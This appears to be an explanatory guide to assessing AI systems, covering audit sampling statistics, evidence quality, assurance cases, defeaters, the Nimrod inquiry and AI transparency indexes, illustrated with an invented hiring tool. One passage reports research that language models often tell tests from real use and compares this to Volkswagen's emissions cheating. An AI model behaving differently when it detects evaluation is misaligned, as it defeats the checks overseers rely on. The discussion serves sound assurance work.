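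Journal of Accountancy has discussed concerns about the credibility of the "fast and easy" SOC reports that technology vendors have begun to promise. Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that AICPA opened a consultation the same month on proposed changes to the SOC 2 criteria.

### How many records to check

An assessor usually can't read every record, so the scheme should specify how many to sample. Suppose an employer using the hiring tool commissions a separate assessment of human oversight. The criterion is that a recruiter reads each application the tool selects and records a decision and a reason before inviting anyone. A record is faulty if it is missing, gives no reason or is dated after the invitation.

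The employer has thousands of these records, and the assessor wants to show that fewer than 5% are faulty. If exactly 5% were faulty, the chance of picking 59 at random and finding nothing wrong would be

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

which is just under 5%. So if all 59 records are sound, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all the records are faulty. With 58 records, the chance would be slightly over 5%.

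If one of the 59 is faulty, the assessor has to find the fault rate *p* at which one fault or none would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)⁵⁹ + 59*p*(1 − *p*)⁵⁸ = 0.05

This gives a *p* of about 7.8%, so the assessor can no longer support the 5% claim. With one faulty record, the sample would need 93 records to support that claim. The table gives the sample sizes for other limits, all at 95% confidence.

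| Claim about all the records | Sample needed with no faults | Sample needed with one fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10% are faulty | 29 | 46 |
| Fewer than 5% are faulty | 59 | 93 |
| Fewer than 1% are faulty | 299 | 473 |

An assessor who finds one fault in 59 records can't claim 95% confidence by checking another 34 and passing the employer if they are all sound, because this gives the employer a second chance to pass. If 5% of the records were faulty, the employer would pass on the first sample 4.8% of the time and on the extended sample another 2.6% of the time, or about 7.5% in total. An assessor who is willing to accept one fault should plan to check 93 records from the start.

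Good employers also often fail when the sample is small. An employer with only 2% faulty records would still fail the 59-record test about 70% of the time. Checking 93 records and allowing one fault would reduce this to about 56%.

These results depend on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. Like a trial, the test starts from a presumption, and whoever wants to overturn it has to provide the proof. The calculation above presumes that at least 5% of the records are faulty, so the employer has to show otherwise. If the scheme instead presumed that the employer was within the limit, the assessor would need to find seven faulty records out of 59 to fail the employer at the same significance level. The employer could then pass with six faulty records, about 10% of the sample.

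The arithmetic also assumes that the assessor picks the records at random from a complete list. The best list here is the tool's log of selections. If the assessor picks from the recruiters' folder of completed reviews instead, the sample can't include any selection that nobody reviewed.

Even 59 sound records don't show that the recruiters thought about the applications, because a recruiter could click "agree" and paste in the same reason every time. To check for this, the assessor could look at how long each review took and how often recruiters disagreed with the tool, or watch a few of them work.

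### When the assessor can't get access

Cen and Alur list protecting trade secrets, security and privacy as reasons for companies to limit what an assessor sees, and add that auditors have limited money and expertise to use more access. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* reported in November 2025 that AI developers rarely grant access for this kind of checking.

Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access, meaning they can choose a system's inputs and see its outputs but not its workings. The vendor doesn't have to reveal its code or data, and the auditor can try cases that haven't come up yet and repeat a test after the vendor retrains the model. Most importantly, the results certainly come from the system, whereas a document may describe something the system doesn't do.

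With this access, an assessor could run 1,200 new applications through the hiring tool and compare the selection rates. The assessor couldn't find out whether the vendor had known about a gap in those rates for a year, or whether it followed good practice when it chose the training data. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access has these blind spots and isn't always enough, so their position is closer to that of *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* than that paper's title suggests.

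If a vendor refuses access, the assessor should report which criteria lack evidence. If the assessor accepts the vendor's own description instead, the assessor has to make clear that the conclusion rests on an interview. Assessors may be tempted to accept such descriptions, particularly when the deadline is close and the vendor is paying. The AI Assurance Levels similarly link confidence to access.

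### Tests that measure the wrong thing

An assessor with full access can still run a test that doesn't measure what it's meant to. Suppose the assessor writes 1,200 neat, complete applications to test the hiring tool. Real applicants leave gaps, make spelling mistakes and take career breaks. If the tool treats women worse mainly because of career breaks, a test using the neat applications will miss the problem.

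Adversarial tests show how an agent copes with the scenarios tested. Even a large number of them doesn't provide a failure rate for ordinary use. If 900 tests were a random sample of the agent's real work and it passed them all, an assessor could say with 95% confidence that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time. But testers choose adversarial scenarios because they are difficult, or because somebody has thought of them, so this calculation doesn't apply.

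Some systems also behave differently when someone is testing them. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and pollute less while it lasted. Language models may do something similar without anyone intending it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best model scored 0.83 at distinguishing transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to tell tests from real use.

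Good behaviour in an obvious test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use, although recognising a test doesn't prove that the model will behave better during it. A hiring tool built on a large language model might detect a test, especially if all the applicants live at the same address, but a simple tool that adds up points for experience can't.

The assessor can reduce the problem by using real applications, with the applicants' names and contact details replaced by realistic substitutes. The assessor should also compare the test results with records of live use. If the tool selected 24.5% of women in the test but selects 18% of similar women at an employer already using it, the assessor shouldn't rely on the test until someone has explained the difference.

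### Signs of weak evidence

Undated files are a common warning sign, because a test report without a date might describe last month's version of the tool or one from two years ago. The assessor can ask for the original file and its edit history, or look for an email with the report attached. If nothing establishes the date, the report can't support a claim about the current version.

Evidence is also weaker when the company made it for the audit. Suppose the hiring vendor submits a fairness policy, and the file's history shows it was created two days after the assessor asked for one. This may be innocent, as small companies often do sensible things without writing them down. But the policy is then no better evidence than an interview answer, and can't show what the vendor did last year. Minutes, bug reports and messages between engineers are usually more convincing because nobody wrote them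 to impress an assessor. Review records also deserve a closer look if they all have the same wording or if someone entered them all in a single afternoon.

An assessor can easily miss that test results come from another version of a model, because everything else about them may be in order. A useful safeguard in AI Verify's checklist is to record the code, settings and source data for each version, and when the company deployed it. The assessor can then match a test to the version on sale. If the vendor tested version 2.0 and sells 2.1, it may say that the update changed only the design of the recruiters' screen. The assessor could check this by running the same 100 applications through both versions. If even one decision differed, that would show that the update changed more than the screen.

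## Arguing from evidence to a conclusion with an assurance case

Suppose the assessor has checked everything in the evidence map for the hiring tool and found no errors. The applications were real, the counts of 180 and 147 were right, and customers get the version the vendor tested. The tool therefore meets the criterion. But that doesn't show the tool will treat women fairly in a particular employer's recruitment, which is what the employer wants to know. The employer may attract different applicants. And if the vendor had tested a different 600 women, the tool could easily have selected 140, which is too few to pass.

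Assessors using a list of criteria can miss a gap like this because they check the items one at a time, and nobody has to explain why the items together are enough. An assurance case provides that explanation.

British regulators adopted safety cases partly because prescribing specific measures had worked poorly. According to *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a UK committee in the 1970s found that people complied with such rules without thinking, and that the rules were often out of date by the time they took effect. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the nuclear industry had formally used safety cases since 1965. The approach later spread to oil rigs, railways and military aircraft.

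### The parts of a case

A claim is a statement about the system that can be true or false. Evidence is a record of something people observed or measured. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and people often leave it out because it seems obvious. The context defines what the claim covers, such as the system version and its users. An assumption is something the authors take as true without proving it in the case.

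Engineers usually draw a case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. In words, a small case for the hiring tool might look like this:

The claim is that, at this employer, the tool will select women at no less than four-fifths of the rate at which it selects men. The context is version 2.1 of the tool, at the default cut-off, for customer-service jobs in the UK. The argument is that the tool reached four-fifths in a test and that the employer's use will be like the test. This depends on three smaller claims. The first is that the tool selected 180 of 600 men and 147 of 600 women, and the evidence is the test output, which the assessor recounted. The second is that the employer will use the version and cut-off that the vendor tested, and the evidence is the settings file, which the assessor compared with a customer's copy. The third is that the employer's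 applicants resemble those in the test, for which there is no evidence yet. The assumption is that applicants in the test gave their sex correctly.

The evidence map has no row for the third smaller claim because the criterion covers only the test. The assessor notices this gap when writing down the argument and can ask the employer for some past applications to compare.

### Assurance 2.0

Even with that evidence, the three smaller claims wouldn't guarantee the main one. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) observe that the steps in most assurance cases are inductive, meaning that the smaller claims strongly suggest the larger one without ensuring it. They want steps to be deductive wherever possible, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be.

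This usually requires a side claim, an extra condition that makes the step valid. In the hiring case, it would be "nothing else could push the ratio below four-fifths in use". The side claim needs its own evidence, and this one is hard to support. Early in a project, authors may add a placeholder side claim, with no evidence, as a reminder that the step is incomplete.

Bloomfield and Rushby also set a stricter test for evidence. It isn't enough that the evidence fits the claim, because it might fit the opposite claim equally well. One measure they discuss compares how likely the evidence *e* would be if the claim *c* were true and if it were false:

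(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*))

A result near 1 means strong evidence, a result near 0 means weak evidence, and a negative result means the evidence counts against the claim. If 90% of vendors with fair tools have a written fairness policy, and so do 90% of vendors with unfair ones, the policy scores 0.

The vendor's test does better, but how much better depends on which true ratios are being compared. In a test of this size, a tool whose true ratio is 0.9 would pass the four-fifths mark about 90% of the time, and one whose true ratio is 0.7 would pass about 9% of the time. A pass scores about 0.8 as evidence for 0.9 over 0.7. For true ratios of 0.82 and 0.78, the chances of passing are about 60% and 40%, and the score falls to 0.2. So the test can separate a good tool from a bad one, but it's poor at separating tools close to the four-fifths mark, where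 this one seems to be.

In most cases, Bloomfield and Rushby don't recommend calculating these numbers. They think it is enough to ask informally whether the evidence would look much different if the claim were false.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a stated reason why the argument might fail. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the reasoning, so that the claim could be false even if the evidence is sound.

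The table gives some possible defeaters for the hiring case.

| Defeater | Kind | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor left out applications that would have hurt its result | Undermining | The assessor compared the test with the employers' own lists, and nothing was missing | Answered |
| The test used applications from January to June, and autumn applicants may differ | Undercutting | Selection rates barely changed from month to month | Accepted as a small remaining doubt |
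| Another customer's records show a ratio of 0.6 | Rebutting | The vendor says that customer changed the cut-off, but nobody has checked | Open |
| The tool may have passed by luck | Undercutting | A larger test could settle this | Open |

A case's authors can answer a defeater by showing that the problem doesn't exist, by changing the system or the case to remove it, or by accepting it as a residual doubt if they have examined it and decided that the risk is negligible. Bloomfield and Rushby call a case "indefeasible" when its authors have dealt with every doubt they found and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. A case that meets this standard can still be wrong, but nobody should have noticed a doubt and ignored it.

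The most serious defeater is that the test result may be due to luck. If the true selection rates were the same as those in the test, the vendor would need to test about 49,000 men and 49,000 women before the whole 95% interval for the ratio lay above four-fifths. That is probably impractical, and the doubt is much too large to call negligible. The honest option is to change the claim to "in the vendor's test, the tool reached four-fifths". The evidence supports this claim well, but the employer learns much less from it about its own recruitment.

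An open defeater, meaning an unresolved doubt about the argument, doesn't always stop people from using an assurance case. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) state in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that a case has failed to establish its main claim if a significant doubt can't be eliminated or mitigated. They add that Assurance 2.0 leaves practitioners to set the thresholds for what is good enough, so two teams could apply the method correctly and disagree about the same doubt.

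### AMLAS and the machine-learning part

Assurance 2.0 is a general method that leaves the detailed reasoning for each technology to specialists. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from a group at the University of York, provides that reasoning for machine learning. AMLAS has six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage ends with an argument pattern, a template that the developer fills in with its own claims and evidence.

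One example is a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The whole system must correctly locate pedestrians on or near the crossing from 50 metres away. Developers can't train a model on that sentence, so they translate it into requirements for the model. The model must draw a box around each pedestrian, and no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person.

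Somebody has to judge whether boxes of this size are accurate enough for the car to brake in time. AMLAS requires the developer to justify that judgement in writing and have it validated, usually through expert review or simulation. Translating "fair to women" into a ratio of four-fifths requires a similar judgement, and the scheme for the hiring tool should justify it in the same way.

Experts' judgements also affect the data. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of a model for eye disease, in which three retinal specialists labelled the images. When the specialists settled each label by adjudication instead of a majority vote, the same model made 30% fewer errors. An accuracy figure in an assurance case can therefore depend on how experts resolved their disagreements about the labels.

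The people who verify the model must be sufficiently independent of its developers and must keep the verification data from them. After deployment, the system must monitor whether its main assumptions still hold. For example, if developers assumed that the car would use the model only in daylight, the car could measure the light and return control to the driver when it gets too dark. Brundage and colleagues want something similar for audits of AI companies, with each finding listing its assumptions and lapsing automatically when one stops being true.

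The completed patterns make up a safety case for the machine-learning component only. It rests on the stated assumption that the wider system's safety requirements are right, which engineers have to defend elsewhere. Acceptable levels of risk also come from outside the safety case, for example from existing standards or the performance of a current system. AMLAS mainly suits models that learn from labelled examples before release, so it would fit the hiring tool's scoring model better than a general-purpose chatbot.

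*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) is a complete, public example of an assurance case. It applies AMLAS to the machine-learning component of an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians. The process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence, which suggests that a full case takes a lot of work even for one component with a narrow task.

### Safety cases for the most advanced AI

Developers of general-purpose AI have adopted the idea of an assurance case, but less of the method that supports it. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and its researchers have published several templates and sketches.

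One of these templates, by Goemans and colleagues, is meant to show that a model isn't capable enough to add serious risk of cyberattacks. Feakins and colleagues criticise the template for resting its claim that "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly on evidence, with no argument in between. An expert has judged that the evidence rules out every new kind of attack, but the template doesn't give the reasons, so a reader can't examine them.

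Barrett and colleagues examined another claim in the same case, that incident monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within one day. The case includes a defeater against the evidence for this claim but leaves open whether the developer will fix the problem or accept it. Even without that defeater, the claim would be hard to support, because records of detected attacks can't show how many attacks the monitoring missed. Outsiders can find weaknesses like these in the case before a developer relies on it, although the case is a template and doesn't establish that any particular model is safe.

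Feakins and colleagues drew up an illustrative assurance case whose main claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. One branch addresses the risk of the system helping people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The model learns relevant facts from its training data, and developers can't remove all of them because the data is so large. They therefore train the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests. This training is imperfect, so they also train the model to reason about safety rules before answering. Some risk remains, and a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept it.

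Several steps in this case rest on expert judgement. Experts choose which hazards to include, and the illustration covers only two. They also decide how severe a harm must be to count. Feakins and colleagues cite an influential framework that counts only catastrophes causing billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. That threshold would exclude the harm when a model damages many users' mental health by flattering them. The risk owner also has to decide when to stop reducing the risk. British safety law uses the principle "as low as reasonably practicable", under which an organisation may stop when further work would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This principle is hard to apply when nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe within a factor of ten.

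*Clear, Compelling Arguments* mainly criticises AI developers for writing safety cases too late. Developers usually write them when deciding whether to release a finished model, and argue that it is safe because tests found no serious problem. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, with testing as only one step. They want developers to start a safety case before training and maintain it until they retire the model.

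This criticism is fair, but the comparison with engines has limits. Engineers can calculate the stress on a fan blade from its design, whereas developers can't reliably predict a model's behaviour from how they trained it. So developers rely more on testing, and would still do so if they started the assurance case earlier. Starting earlier would help more with the hiring tool. If the vendor had begun its case before training, it could have examined whether past hiring decisions in the data favoured men.

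### Whether confidence can be a number

An employer comparing two hiring tools might like to know that the assurance case for one tool deserves 90% confidence and the case for the other 70%. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate such figures. Usually, an analyst rates each piece of evidence, and a formula combines the ratings into a score for the main claim.

Graydon and Holloway, who work at NASA, tested 12 of these methods. They reproduced the inventors' own examples where possible, then changed them slightly and looked for absurd results. They found some for nine methods. Of the other three, two had no worked example to reproduce, and one had an example that didn't suit the test.

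In one test, a system had 21 hazards, and the evidence that engineers had dealt with them was mostly good. The overall score for sufficiency was 0.80. Graydon and Holloway then made the evidence for one hazard very bad, but the score fell only to 0.77, so the problem barely showed, much as it would in an average. When they relabelled 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, the score dropped to 0.08, although nothing about the system had changed.

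Another method gave 89.5% confidence that a system was safe when the analyst was 85% sure that the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the 85% to 0.1%, the method still gave 86.4%. Under this method, an analyst who is almost certain that the list is missing a hazard should still be fairly confident that the system is safe.

They concluded that there was no plausible justification for relying on these methods to decide which critical systems to use. They also worried that a precise figure would make people trust an analysis more than it deserved.

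Bloomfield and Rushby had proposed calculating confidence in the main claim by multiplying the confidence in each smaller claim, or by adding up the doubts. In their reply, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they no longer recommend either method for general use. Both give very low figures for large cases. With 20 independent claims at 95% confidence each, multiplication gives 36% confidence in the main claim, and adding the doubts gives zero.

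Their new method averages confidence in the smaller claims if each covers a separate part of the problem, but allows it to rise if they give different reasons to believe the same thing. The method then multiplies the result by confidence in the side claim. This gives much more sensible results in the example with the list of hazards, where confidence is 76.5% when the analyst is 85% sure that the list is complete and about 0.1% when the analyst is 0.1% sure.

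More importantly, they calculate a number only after people have checked the logic and dealt with the defeaters. Very bad evidence for one of 21 hazards would stop the assessment before anyone calculated an average. This answers the worst of the NASA examples, but by leaving the difficult decision to human reviewers. The number then helps with smaller questions, such as which part of a case most needs more evidence.

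The new method can still be sensitive to how the writers of a case divide up a claim. Two claims with confidence of 95% and 50% average 72.5%. Replacing the first with ten claims at 95% raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because a case should divide naturally and splitting a claim would also change the confidence in each piece. That argument is convincing for one test split into ten smaller tests, but less so for a list of hazards, which a vendor can make as long as it likes.

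Even a good formula needs reliable ratings. In an experiment that Graydon and Holloway describe, 31 master's students rated the strength of short arguments on a five-point scale and later rated some of them again. Their two ratings of the same argument typically differed by 0.6 to 1 point. Professionals may be more consistent, but the difference between 88% and 91% still shouldn't be given much weight.

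It is also hard to find out whether the final figures are right. Srivastava and Sah require stated confidence to match how often the conclusions turn out to be true, where this can be checked. Weather forecasters can check their forecasts every day, but serious accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential, so researchers have little to check the figures against.

### Nimrod and confirmation bias

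On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had written a safety case for the aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's extract from *The Nimrod Review*, the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave. The inquiry called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers.

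*Normalisation of deviance*, in the London Review of Books, reports the inquiry's finding that the Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, blamed a widespread belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believed this treated the safety case as paperwork.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer and probably the best-known critic of safety cases, thinks the format encourages this mistake. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias first among the problems she identifies. Authors who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is safe. She has also suggested that regulators who read the case may adopt its authors' way of thinking instead of opposing it. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research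 suggesting that writing a case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases against these criticisms but consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. They reject some objections as based on false premises, such as the idea that people write cases only at the end of development. They add that people can ask of any safety activity whether it is effective and worth its cost. Habli and Hawkins helped to write AMLAS, so their concession about confirmation bias is more persuasive than their defence of safety cases.

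Ladkin (2014), replying to Leveson's argument on a mailing list for safety engineers, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from the same bias. The question is reasonable, but Ladkin assumed that these engineers don't suffer badly from it.

The Nimrod inquiry supports both sides. It shows that experts can spend years on a case and miss a fatal fire risk. But Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the inquiry's finding that a case drawn up with proper skill and care would have identified the risk and prevented the accident. Haddon-Cave complained that the people who wrote the case had assumed the aircraft was safe when they should have been managing its risks. They would probably have kept that assumption if they had written no case.

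Some AI researchers worry about a similar problem. Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, has argued that safety cases harm people's thinking and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. That is true of the cases they recommend, but less true of one that a developer writes in the week before a release.

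### What independent challenge adds

Bloomfield and Rushby consider competent outside reviewers a good defence against confirmation bias, but note that they usually arrive late and only from time to time. By then, the people writing the case have chosen the claims and the evidence, and a reviewer can spend all the available time checking what is there. QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod case shows that appointing an independent adviser isn't enough.

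Recording defeaters gives reviewers more useful material to examine. If a vendor's case lists no serious doubts, the vendor probably hasn't looked for any. The people writing a case can also treat their own bias as a defeater, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes "personal bias has affected the case" among the doubts to consider. Reviewers can also compare the list with defeaters from other projects. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) classifies defeaters from published safety cases but leaves testing the classification with users to future work.

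A stronger form of challenge is a countercase, in which a separate team argues that the main claim is false. The team needs only one strong defeater to succeed. If it works in complete isolation, it may raise objections that have little to do with the original argument, so it helps to begin from the claims in the existing case. In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that the usefulness of countercases still had to be evaluated in practice.

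The second team would try to show that the hiring tool selects women at less than four-fifths of the men's rate. It would have little reason to recount the 147 women. It would probably start with the customer whose records show a ratio of 0.6 and ask to see the cut-off that customer was using.

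## Recording the judgement calls that remain

Even thorough testing and challenge leave some questions for the assessor to answer. For example, if the scheme for the hiring tool adopts the full wording of the US guidelines, the assessor has to decide whether the gap between men and women is practically as well as statistically significant.

A judgement record is a written account of an assessment judgement. It works if a competent outsider can follow how the decision was made and see where they would have decided differently.

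### What financial auditors have to write down

International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 230 sets out what financial auditors must record. The Irish edition, from the audit regulator IAASA (2022), requires records that an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit could understand. The records must show what the auditors did and when, what evidence they obtained, which significant matters arose, what they concluded, and which significant professional judgements they made in reaching those conclusions.

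The Hong Kong edition, from the accountancy body HKICPA, requires the file to give a sufficient and appropriate record of the basis for the auditor's report. The experienced auditor can come from inside or outside the firm but must have practical experience, so the file doesn't have to make sense to everybody. The equivalent reader for the hiring tool would know what a cut-off and a significance test are. A rejected applicant might not, and would need a plainer explanation in the published report.

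ICAEW's *Documentation of significant professional judgements* notes that recording every judgement is neither necessary nor practicable, and that auditors need to record a judgement only when it is important for a proper understanding of the audit. Similarly, the assessor of the hiring tool needn't explain why they reran 100 applications instead of 120, but should explain why a gap of 5.5 percentage points does or doesn't matter, because the opposite answer would reverse the result.

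ISA 230 has two more requirements that AI schemes could copy directly. The file must show who did the work and when they finished it. If the auditor found information that conflicts with the final conclusion on a significant matter, the file must also show how the auditor dealt with it. Under this second requirement, an assessor couldn't leave out the customer whose records show a ratio of 0.6 and would have to record how they dealt with that result.

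For an AI assessment, a usable record would contain the question, the exact wording of the criterion, the options, the evidence on both sides, the reasons, any dissent, what would change the answer, the name of whoever decided, and the date. Schemes revise their criteria, so without the exact wording, a reader two years later may be looking at a different version. If the record mentions only the chosen answer and not the other options, the reader can't tell that there was a choice.

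ISA 230 also requires auditors to prepare their documentation on a timely basis. An assessor who records the reasons for a judgement three months later, after the vendor has complained, will probably remember mainly the reasons that answer the complaint.

### Major and minor nonconformities

Certification bodies record a judgement about the severity of each failure they find. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for these bodies, calls a failure to fulfil a requirement a "nonconformity". In its 2015 edition, a nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it doesn't. The auditor must record each one against a specific requirement and identify the evidence for it.

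Before granting a certificate, the certification body must verify that the organisation has corrected any major nonconformity, but it can accept a plan to correct a minor one. An auditor who wants to keep the client happy therefore has a reason to grade a nonconformity as minor.

Suppose the hiring vendor's own procedure requires a comparison of men and women before every release, but one of its last 12 releases went out without one. One auditor could call this minor because the vendor followed the procedure for the other 11. Another could call it major because the release without a comparison introduced a new scoring model. The standard also allows an auditor to treat several related minor nonconformities as a major one, since together they may reveal a systemic failure. An auditor who finds three missing signatures, for example, has to decide whether they are separate oversights or evidence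 of such a failure.

So the two definitions narrow the choice of grade, but the auditor still has to make it. If the auditor records only the requirement, the evidence and the grade, a reader can check that the failure happened but can't tell why the auditor graded it minor. One more sentence giving the reason would usually be enough, for example "minor, because the skipped release changed only the design of the recruiters' screen". A reader could then check whether the release changed anything else.

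The standard also requires the audit team to record any unresolved disagreement with the client about evidence or findings. AI schemes should require the same for unresolved disagreements within the team.

### A record for the hiring tool

A full record for the question about the hiring tool might look like this. The whole example is invented, including the assessors and their decision.

| Entry | Content |
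|---|---|
| Question | Is the difference between the selection rates for men and women significant in practical terms? |
| Criterion | "At the default cut-off, the tool selects men and women at rates close enough to meet the scheme's pass mark." |
| Pass mark | "The women's rate must be at least four-fifths of the men's. A smaller difference also fails if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms." The scheme does not define "practical". |
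| Options | Met or not met. We also considered waiting for a larger test, but the vendor told us it would take five months. |
| Facts we agree on | On 14 July 2026, version 2.1 selected 180 of 600 men and 147 of 600 women, a ratio of 0.82. If the tool selected both at the same rate, a gap this large would appear in about 3% of such tests. We recounted the output, reran 100 applications and found no errors. |
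| Evidence for "not met" | At the men's rate, the tool would have selected 180 women. It selected 33 fewer, so nearly one in five of those women missed out. |
| Evidence for "met" | The ratio is above four-fifths. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0.5 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true gap may be trivial. |
| Evidence we gave no weight | Another customer's records show a ratio of 0.6. The vendor says this customer changed the cut-off. We have not checked. |
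| Decision and reasons | Not met. The second sentence of the pass mark covers only gaps too small to fail the four-fifths rule. When the tool selects 30% of men, those are gaps of up to 6 points, and this one is 5.5. If 5.5 points is too small to matter, the sentence has almost no effect. We settled on this reading after we had seen the result. |
| Dissent | Daniel Osei would record "met". The vendor knew about the four-fifths mark before the test but could not have known how we would read "practical". He thinks we should resolve an unclear rule in favour of the organisation that has to follow it. |
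| What would change our answer | A definition of "practical" from the scheme's owner that allows a gap of 5.5 points, or a larger test of the same version that puts the gap below 2 points. |
| Decided by | Ruth Calder, lead assessor, 9 September 2026 |

Osei's argument is good, and a reader could finish this record and agree with him, which isn't a fault in the record. The admission that the assessors chose their reading after seeing the result also weakens their case, and people tend to leave such admissions out.

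Now suppose that Calder had instead written this:

> Fairness: reviewed, acceptable. RC

With the full record, a second reviewer can redo the arithmetic, reject the argument about 5.5 and 6 points, or ask why nobody checked the other customer's cut-off. The vendor knows that a larger test could change the result. The scheme's owner can see that "practical" needs a definition, and the next assessor can treat the next vendor the same way.

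With the short record, the reviewer can't tell whether Calder noticed that the difference was significant, which version she had in mind, or what she compared the result with. "Acceptable" isn't one of the scheme's two results. The reviewer has to trust her or redo the assessment, and nobody can show that the note is wrong.

A long record can have the same defect. An assessor could write four pages about the test and the statistics and then conclude that "in our professional judgement, the difference is not material". A reader would see that the assessor had worked hard but wouldn't know why 33 women were too few to matter.

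Even a good record may not show what persuaded the assessor, because it contains the argument they were willing to defend. Calder could have disliked the vendor from the first meeting and found her reasons afterwards. But others can still test the reasons she gave, whatever her motive.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Some published assessments let outsiders see much of how the judgements were made. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Every indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a satisfactory disclosure.

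Two team members independently scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 89.4%, up from 85.3% in 2024 and 85.2% in 2023. They discussed each of the 138 disagreements, reached a consensus and wrote a justification.

Even with an agreement rate of nearly 90%, the 138 disagreements average between 10 and 11 per company, on a scale of 100 points. Most companies scored between 26 and 46, so their order within that range could easily depend on how the scorers settled their disagreements. A scheme that copies this method could mark the disputed items in its published results.

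The team then sent each company its scores and justifications, including the companies that had refused to submit a report. Companies initially had a week to respond, and many followed up with long email exchanges and meetings. On average, they clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, rising 19 points to 66.

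The average final score was 40.69, so nearly a quarter of it came from this stage. Some of that gain serves the Index's purpose, because a company that publishes something new has become more transparent, and some of it corrects mistakes. But companies that put in more effort also score higher, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge, and a company with a large policy team can contest more indicators. To distinguish these causes, a reader would want the first score, the final score and the reason for each change. The same applies to any scheme that lets a vendor respond to a draft.

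The Index also shows why names and dates matter. Kevin Klyman, one of its lead authors, started a job at Google, one of the scored companies, in October 2025. The Index discloses this, and also that the team had finalised the scores before he started and that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions. With these details, readers who still have doubts know what to ask about.

### The AI Safety Index

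The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies much more on expert judgement. For the summer edition, seven experts graded nine AI companies in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Each expert graded only the domains that matched their expertise. The institute gave them 37 indicators with the evidence for each, but no fixed weights, so one expert could give most weight to whistleblowing and another to company structure. The institute then averaged the grades within each domain and averaged the domain results.

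The institute published the evidence that the panel saw, so anyone can grade the companies and compare their grades with the panel's. It also quotes the reviewers at length. But it keeps the individual grades confidential and doesn't publish their spread. If four reviewers graded a company in one domain, an average of C could mean that all four gave it a C, or that two gave it an A and two an F. Readers can't tell from the average whether the reviewers agreed or fundamentally disagreed about the company.

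Confidentiality may make reviewers franker about companies they have to deal with. The institute could still publish the highest and lowest grades in each domain, or the standard deviation, without saying who gave which grade. If there are only a few reviewers, though, readers might be able to guess.

In one place, the report describes reviewers disagreeing about companies that disclose little about governance. Some found "not much to evaluate", while others gave weight to the absence of any reported whistleblower or retaliation incidents. They had the same evidence but interpreted the missing information differently. A scheme can set one rule for all reviewers to follow in such cases. The Transparency Index gives no point when a company discloses nothing, which makes sense for an index of disclosure but would be harsher in an index of safety.

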